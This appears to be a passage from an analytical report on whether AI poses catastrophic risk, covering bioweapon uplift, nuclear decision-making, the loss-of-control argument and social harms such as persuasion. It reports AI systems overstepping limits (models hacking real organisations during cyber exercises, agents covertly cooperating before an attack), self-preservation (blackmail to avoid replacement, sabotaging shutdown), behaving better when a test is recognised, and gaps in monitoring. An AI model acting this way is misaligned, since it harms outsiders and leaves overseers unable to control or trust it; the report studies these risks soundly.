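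Safeguards also work only on the models that have them. Anthropic offers the public a version of its best model with strong biological restrictions, called Fable, and lets biomedical research organisations apply for a less restricted version, called Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company can't control access like this once it has published a model's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its weights, and its V4 Pro model scored 52 percent on the virology test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Mythos 5.1 scored not much higher, at 58 percent. If models like V4 Pro give dangerous help, the caution of two American companies will delay its spread by months at most.

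### Intent and defence

Whether somebody would use the help depends partly on how many people could. The expected number of successful biological attacks a year is *N* × *w* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people able to attempt one, *w* is the share of them who would attempt one in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 10,000 people have the ability, one in a million of them would use it in a given year, and a tenth of attempts succeed, the expected rate is one successful attack every thousand years. If AI raises the number of capable people to a million and changes nothing else, the expected rate rises to one every ten years.

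These figures are invented, but they show why the argument needs so few malicious people. The argument may go wrong if the success rate falls, as it probably would, because people who rely on a chatbot for their ability are likely to fail more often than trained virologists. *w* may also be tiny, because most terrorists want to frighten an enemy or win a cause, and a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Governments face the same problem, which is one reason to think they would not deliberately start a pandemic. For an attack meant to kill millions, *w* is almost impossible to know, since the few groups that have wanted to do something like this failed.

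Defence against pandemics has a poor record. COVID-19 killed millions even though the first vaccines arrived within a year of the virus's discovery, and someone who chose a pathogen for its effects might choose a worse one. The best counterargument is that defenders also have AI, along with legal access to laboratories and far more money. In Anthropic's June exercise, teams of two took 16 hours to produce a plan for protecting a crop, which graders thought would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. But a plan is digital work, and defenders are slowed by physical work just as attackers are. AI may shorten the design of a vaccine much more than its testing, manufacture and delivery. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for unusual outbreaks avoid some of that delay because they act earlier.

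The biological argument is therefore plausible but unproven. AI clearly supplies expert knowledge, but by mid-2025 it had not given novices much measurable help with the physical work. The evidence on more capable models and better-trained users comes mostly from paper exercises that the developers ran themselves.

### Nuclear war and the time to decide

States with nuclear weapons already have the expertise to build them, so AI matters here because of how it could affect decisions about their use. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time officers have to judge whether a warning is real, brief their leader and present options, and the leader has to choose one. AI could affect this process through early warning, targeting and the software that advises commanders.

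Better early warning would make war less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, because it can process huge amounts of data quickly. Yet even a very good system would mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

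0.99 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the figure would rise only to about 9 percent. Somebody still has to doubt the machine, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did on 26 September 1983, when a warning system reported an American strike that was not happening. An officer whose system had been right for years might find that harder.

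Successful AI targeting could make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping some weapons hidden or protected so that it can strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, a first strike would look less suicidal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command systems, or the nuclear weapons themselves, especially quickly. Even if the rival's leaders only suspected that they could lose their arsenal, they would have a reason to put it on higher alert or to fire first in a crisis.

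According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the US Department of Defense is developing a decision-support network that uses AI to analyse incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions, and its strategy includes linking nuclear command and control to that network. If a rival can see, decide and strike within minutes, waiting to check a report becomes more dangerous, so both sides may act on worse information than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that automated systems, incomplete information and frightened people can together cause a war without any AI deciding to start one.

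Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons or military AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to this for decisions on nuclear weapons, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed at their 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). About a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. The two leaders had also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS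 News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), which could help if officials used it during a false alarm.

These promises address only part of the danger, because they rule out only a machine that launches missiles on its own. Few governments seem to want one, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that weaker states losing ground might be tempted. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. A president with four minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation would still count as "involved" under these promises. To protect the time leaders have to decide, an agreement would have to limit what the software does before the human sees anything, which would be much harder to check.

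Researchers cannot run controlled trials of nuclear crises, so the evidence here is mostly reasoning and a handful of Cold War accidents. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes the pressures that escalate a conflict from the ability of governments to calm it. Skilled crisis management could have offset strong pressures during the decades without nuclear war, so that record does not show that the pressures were weak. AI may increase the pressures by shortening the time for decisions, and may weaken crisis management by flooding governments with false information. It could also improve warning and communication. The paper rates an overall increase in the probability of war between great powers "somewhat likely", which seems to be about the strongest claim the evidence supports.

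### A separate risk or a multiplier

AI worsens the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war, which were recognised as global catastrophic risks before chatbots existed. A pandemic still requires a pathogen and a nuclear war still requires warheads, however good the software. Cheap air travel also makes pandemics more dangerous, but nobody lists it as a global catastrophic risk. On this view, AI increases existing risks rather than being a separate one, and the misuse argument is a reason to spend more on biosecurity and arms control.

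AI could add a great deal of risk even if it only makes existing dangers more likely. If it doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war, it would add as much risk of nuclear war as all other causes combined. There are also practical reasons to treat AI separately. The same few companies build systems that affect biology, warfare and computer security, and the institutions that guard against epidemics or count warheads have no authority over those companies. Safeguards on one model can also reduce several dangers at once. This shows that AI contributes to those dangers, but not that it could cause a separate catastrophe of its own.

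Whether AI misuse needs its own entry in a list of catastrophic risks therefore depends on the list's purpose. An entry for AI is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but it adds no way for very large numbers of people to die that pandemics and nuclear war do not already cover. AI would count as a separate cause of mass death only if it posed a danger that would remain even if the world had secured every pathogen and dismantled every warhead.

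## The argument from loss of control

A world that had secured every pathogen and dismantled every warhead could still lose control of its AI systems. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests, and it could happen even if nobody wanted to do harm. The argument that it could cause a catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Developers will build AI that outperforms people at planning and research.
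2. Such a system may have aims that nobody intended.
3. For most aims, it helps to keep operating, gain resources and avoid correction.
4. Oversight may fail to catch this in time.
5. The result could be mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the argument that adds a step, in which an AI that can improve itself far surpasses human intelligence in a short time. This step makes the danger more sudden, but the argument does not need it, because people might still be unable to correct a system that took twenty years to surpass them.

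### AI that does research

Several very rich companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people, and no known law of nature rules this out. AI now helps with the research, which is a more specific reason to expect them to succeed. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each improvement made the next one easier.

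Such a cycle speeds up only if AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, all later doublings happen within 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months of the start, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit, such as the supply of chips. If each takes 1.3 times as long, because the easy discoveries have already been made, the fifth doubling takes almost three years. Nobody knows whether the real ratio is above or below 1.

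Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that critics hold the figure against the company. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, and people supervised the work. The figure also implies a smaller gain in speed than one might think, because the human part of the work limits the overall speed until very little of it is left. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

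Outside testers have found it hard to measure how capable the newest models are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, so METR based this judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

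By November METR was less comfortable. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the testers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

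AI does not yet outperform people at research in general, but the first premise needs much less extrapolation than it did when the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared in 2023.

### Aims that nobody intended

Swoboda and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to specify what one wants with the story of King Midas, an example they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Developers of language models face a slightly different problem, because they reward behavior, and different aims can produce the same behavior. A model rewarded when its software passes a test might acquire the aim of writing good software or only of passing tests. Nobody can tell which aim it has until it finds a way to pass the tests without writing good software.

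The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks a superintelligent system would not make this kind of mistake. "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values," she told *El País* in 2024, in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. She is right that systems can understand what people mean, since current models rarely take a request as literally as the god took Midas's. But a system, like a fraudster, can understand what people value without acting on it.

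In 2026 several models did harmful things that nobody had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

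*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It reports that later disclosures showed the agents had been communicating and cooperating beforehand. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 Statement and has a view to defend, but OpenAI has also published its own account of the attack.

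Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later revised this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation is better because a misconfiguration cannot account for the British case, where the testers had provided internet access on purpose.

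These incidents fall short of the second premise in its frightening form. The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, in hacking exercises run without the usual security filters. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That suggests such conduct is rare, although the search closely examined only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed enough signs of internet access. The incidents are good evidence that models can pursue a goal past the limits their users had in mind, but not that any model has a lasting aim of its own.

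### Why resistance might pay

Very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, and it will no longer pursue its old goals if people rewrite them. More computing power, money or influence would help with almost any task. This pattern does not depend on consciousness, fear of death or dislike of people.

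The pattern has limits, which a simple calculation brings out. Suppose that reaching a goal has value *V* by the system's own measure, that people will otherwise shut the system down with probability *q*, and that resisting would prevent this at a cost *c*. Resistance pays when

*qV* > *c*.

A system whose training strongly emphasized obedience has a high *c*, so it would accept correction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis of October 2026, therefore treats the premise as conditional: control over resources might help a system achieve its objective, but this does not mean every capable AI must seek power.

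Part of *c* is the risk of getting caught, which falls as the system becomes more skilful. A weak model might cooperate because resistance would fail, while a stronger model with the same goals might resist. A long record of good behaviour by weak systems is therefore only modest evidence of how strong ones will behave.

Experiments in artificial settings have produced the predicted behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 models, from several developers, acting as agents with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs of one version of this scenario. The same year, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would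 shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed these situations to encourage misconduct. The fall from 79 to 7 also suggests that o3 resisted shutdown mostly because it would have interrupted the work o3 had been told to finish, and not because of a survival instinct. But the third premise does not require a survival instinct, and a system that disables its off switch to finish some mathematics problems is behaving as the premise predicts.

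### Whether people would notice in time

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to show that the company's models are under control. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undetected, and that the company would probably limit the harm from several less severe kinds of misalignment. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blog noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

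METR agreed with the rating but not with much of the case for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a low risk of catastrophe as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

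METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement, because a safety case that depends on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable release, whereas good monitoring might keep a more capable model safe. If testers cannot find the upper limit of a model's abilities, a developer could pass the point where the case fails without knowing. METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It was published under an agreement that let the company veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. The review shows only that Anthropic had not proved its models were aligned, not that they were misaligned.

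Dangerous behaviour is harder to test for when models recognise tests. In the blackmail study, Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. This is a correlation, and what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour. But the difference is large, and an effect in this direction would make tests look too reassuring.

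Suppose that 5 percent of models have a serious hidden misalignment, that a test catches 80 percent of these models if they don't recognise it as a test, and that well-behaved models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 5 percent to about 1 percent. If the misaligned models recognise the test and it catches only 10 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.5 percent. The test result looks the same in both cases. METR (2026) raised this concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk. The August report concedes that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe".

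The incidents of 2026 also show that unauthorised access can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which was found only in August, while staff were collecting material for METR. A later search covered 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so it relied on Claude to review those that a first scan had flagged. Using AI to supervise AI is probably unavoidable at this scale, but the supervising model could miss a fault that it shares with the model it supervises.

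*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can understand, monitor and interrupt. The paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate *G*, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that the gap can widen even while oversight improves, if AI capabilities improve faster.

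### Physical limits and chances to intervene

The best-known reply to the argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), an essay in the magazine *Noema*. It accepts, for the sake of discussion, that superintelligence is possible, but argues that a superintelligence would still have to overcome many physical constraints before it could destroy humanity, and that each would give people a "natural" checkpoint at which to intervene. According to the essay, a species causes another's extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it or altering its environment. The essay argues that AI cannot hunt people, that its owners control its effect on the climate, and that it depends on people for energy, chips and buildings rather than competing with them for resources.

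Richards and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because people are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". It could do without people only if everything from mining to chip factories were automated, and robotics lags far behind software. They accept that AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but think the answer is to stop governments from building such systems. They would counter an AI's attempts to manipulate people into helping it much as companies counter phishing, with training and better software.

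The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", and assumed that they would then turn the computers off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues answer by separating the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, which they think are nearly useless. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and finding software flaws could make money, recruit helpers, enter other computer systems without permission, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and finance that shutting it down would do serious damage. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising but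 doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined.

Their treatment of the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which makes it easy to imagine a system getting round any obstacle. But a system better than people at everything would still need electricity and spare parts. Richards and colleagues are right that an AI which killed everybody tomorrow would soon stop working, but wrong to treat its dependence on people as protection. Farmers depend on their cattle and still control them. An AI could likewise need human workers for decades without needing eight billion of them, or needing them to be in charge. The dependence argument is therefore good against sudden extinction but rather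 poor against loss of control.

One of the earlier checkpoints, Anthropic's threshold for automated research, has since been partly tested. Even with access to private company data, METR could say only that the models had plausibly crossed it. If careful reviewers cannot recognise a checkpoint even months afterwards, people have little chance to intervene. Richards and colleagues also expected people to decide what AI could access, but in the four Anthropic incidents a configuration error determined this. However, nothing irreversible happened, and testers changed their practices. The British institute, for example, no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

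### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the first premise more deeply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan also wrote the 2023 reply to the Statement with two others. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world through the same slow process as other general-purpose technologies, and under human control. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

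They separate three stages that people tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. The last stage, diffusion, can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products", meaning that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. On this view, real-world power comes from deployment, so no system will acquire much of it overnight.

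Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control an AI without being cleverer than it. Organisations already manage powerful systems with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on access. They argue that an AI that interpreted its instructions in a dangerously literal way would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They regard deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem. As the main defence against catastrophe, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from damage.

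*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, has held up better in some parts than in others. The gap between tests and reliable work persists, as METR saw when a model that solved record-breaking tasks chose the wrong measures of success. It is also fair to say that AI is spreading slowly through much of the economy. But AI developers are not typical employers, and Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose steeply in six months. If control fails first inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection. This is one reason METR began examining agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

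The security incidents partly support each side. Ordinary engineering, in the form of correct configuration and stricter limits on access, would have prevented most of the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But skilled organisations got that engineering wrong even in tests they knew to be risky. If models recognise tests, there is also less reason to expect a dangerous system to fail in minor jobs first, because it might behave well in those and badly in major ones.

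*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is normal. That seems right, because how fast a technology spreads is weak evidence of whether people can still correct it once it has spread. The reply also infers from this point that the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction, which does not follow either.

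### From lost control to mass death

Anyone who argues that losing control of a powerful AI system could be catastrophic also has to explain how large numbers of people would die. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of three possible means: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately making the climate uninhabitable. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how the team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all, then looked for a scenario that would refute it.

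- **Nuclear war.** RAND thought extinction unlikely even if an AI set off every warhead in the world, of which there are more than 12,000. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors somewhere.

- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive. RAND took this route more seriously, because it could not exclude an even deadlier pandemic. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find another way to reach them.

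- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming, even if AI accelerated it, would probably leave some places where people could live. Industrial production of far more potent greenhouse gases could in principle leave none, but the AI would have to arrange production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarizes RAND's findings as showing that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely routes to extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat. That summary is fair as long as "climate change" excludes deliberate climate change. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND found that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. To cause extinction, an AI would need to adopt that objective,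 control the relevant physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep running without human maintenance. RAND could not show that AI would definitely be an extinction threat in any scenario, but it could not rule one out.

RAND doubts that AI could cause human extinction mainly because some people would survive. The study is a good argument against confident predictions of extinction, but it has little bearing on the more modest claim that AI could kill 10 million people.

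RAND's scenario also assumes more than the loss-of-control argument requires, because its AI must have human extinction as a goal. In the usual argument, people die as a side effect, because a system takes resources they need or resists their attempts to stop it. The danger could arise more easily if the AI doesn't need to intend harm, but total extinction is then harder to explain, since a system without the goal of killing people has little reason to hunt down the last survivors.

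*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis, starts with a faulty or misused system and traces the damage forward, whereas RAND starts with human extinction and looks for a means. For the outcome to be existential, the fault must affect the physical world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and cause a civilisation-scale disaster, and recovery must then fail. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that a model misbehaved, or that it is brilliant at mathematics, does not establish the other steps. The analysis gives no probability for the whole sequence, and there are no data for several of the steps.

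The argument covers three distinct permanent outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. If humanity were disempowered, people might live comfortably but lose any realistic way to change their civilisation's course. RAND did not test this outcome, which would not require a weapon or a sudden disaster because people might hand over power to AI systems gradually.

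Loss of control is a distinct danger because an AI could disempower people without killing them. Two of the three means of killing that RAND considers are nuclear war and pandemics, so arms control and biosecurity would reduce the death toll from a misaligned AI as well as from a human attacker. But neither would help people regain control from an AI that had disempowered them. Such an outcome, like a permanent world tyranny, could be existential without causing 10 million deaths.

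### Observation and inference

The first premise has the most support from observation. AI already leads a substantial share of the research at one leading developer, but it is an inference that this trend will continue until AI surpasses people at planning and research generally. The second has partial support, since models have exceeded their instructions and harmed outsiders while pursuing assigned tasks, but lasting aims that conflict with human interests remain an inference. The third rests mainly on reasoning about goals, though models have acted as it predicts in laboratory experiments designed to provoke that behavior.

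People have also seen oversight fail, with consequences they could contain. We can only infer that it would fail against a system capable of catastrophe, but METR's review makes that inference more reasonable, because it was mainly the systems' limited capability, rather than oversight, that prevented worse harm. The fifth premise rests on inference alone, since no AI system has ever permanently escaped human correction, and nobody has observed one causing deaths on anything like the scale in question. Better evidence about today's models could greatly strengthen or weaken the first four premises, but it would not show how many people a system beyond human control would kill.

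## The argument from slow social harm

AI could also damage health gradually, by changing how people work, govern and fight, even if no terrorist uses it and no system escapes control. Five doctors and public health researchers made this case three weeks before the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways in which the misuse of narrow AI threatens health, and a separate danger from self-improving AGI. Two of the five, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, held senior posts in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

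The argument relies on the social determinants of health, the conditions outside medicine that shape how long and how well people live, such as work, income, safety and political power. A man who loses his job may fall behind on the rent, drink more and put off seeing a doctor. If he then dies of a heart attack, his death certificate will record only the heart attack. Because millions of people share such conditions, a small rise in each person's risk can cause many deaths that nobody can trace individually, so researchers find them by comparing populations.

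### Three routes to ill health

The first route is the control and manipulation of people. AI can sort and analyse very large collections of personal data, including images, which helps whoever holds the data to target propaganda or watch dissidents. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, the publisher's summary, gives as examples the Kenyan elections of 2013 and 2017, the 2016 American presidential election and the 2017 French one. It also mentions China's Social Credit System and at least 75 other countries that were expanding AI surveillance. Federspiel and colleagues expect convincing fake video to add to the harm by destroying trust or stirring up conflict, which would then damage health.

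The second route is lethal autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack human targets without human supervision. Manufacturers could fit them to small drones and produce them cheaply enough to kill "at an industrial scale".

The third is the loss of work. Federspiel and colleagues cite estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade. They note that unemployment is associated with worse health, and that automation has so far tended to move income from workers to the owners of capital. They accept that ending dull or dangerous work would do a lot of good, but point out that nobody knows how people would cope if work were unavailable or unnecessary.

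The claim about AGI is that machines much more intelligent than people might harm or subjugate them, deliberately or not, especially once connected to vehicles, robots and weapons. This claim depends on the premises about loss of control, so evidence about elections, drones and jobs can't establish it. A reader can accept all three routes to harm and reject the existential claim, or the reverse.

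Federspiel and colleagues wanted governments to prohibit some types and uses of AI, and called for a moratorium on self-improving AGI until effective regulation was in place. The publisher's headline described this as a halt to AI research and development, which is much broader. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian report, described the proposal correctly. Federspiel and colleagues also asked health professionals to campaign for safe AI on the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious enough threat can justify action before proof is complete.

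### How well AI changes minds

In 2023 the evidence for manipulation came mostly from elections held before modern chatbots existed, but researchers have since tested chatbots directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted about something neutral.

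AI moved opinion by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and had eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters who came back for coaching with the AI that had beaten them then reached 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from 37 to about 12.

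AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but it is harder to apply when a chatbot makes 37 claims in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants were poor at telling the two apart.

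When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving had disappeared after four and a half months.

These experiments also guaranteed that the persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that had to arise naturally in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever this fitted the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single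 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, Velez and colleagues put the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot found a chance to persuade in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Users who got more of the hidden arguments were no more persuaded than those who got fewer. Users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

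This is good evidence that a company could not easily steer a country by changing a chatbot's hidden instructions. It is weaker evidence about a determined government, which might also retrain the model, argue on many subjects and leave people no rival product to switch to. Velez and colleagues also tested only one issue, and their participants knew they were in a study.

Results outside experiments have been similar so far. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of this effect in the real world. That may partly be because campaigns have only begun to use AI for persuasion. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described campaigns as still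 experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters.

The mass persuasion part of the first route therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023. This doesn't apply to surveillance, since a government that can identify every protester doesn't need to persuade anyone. None of these experiments measured trust, conflict or illness, so they didn't test the later steps in the causal chain.

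### Weapons and work

Autonomous weapons fit awkwardly into an argument about slow harm, because they kill people directly. They are also the only one of the three routes that could produce a recognisable mass killing. But drones don't copy themselves as viruses do, so if one in five killed somebody, killing 10 million people would take 50 million drones, along with the factories to build them and the crews to transport and launch them. Only a state, or several, could do that. The weapons might matter most to a regime that already wanted to kill on this scale, because it would need fewer soldiers willing to take part.

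AI's ability to do paid work has grown quickly since 2023. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

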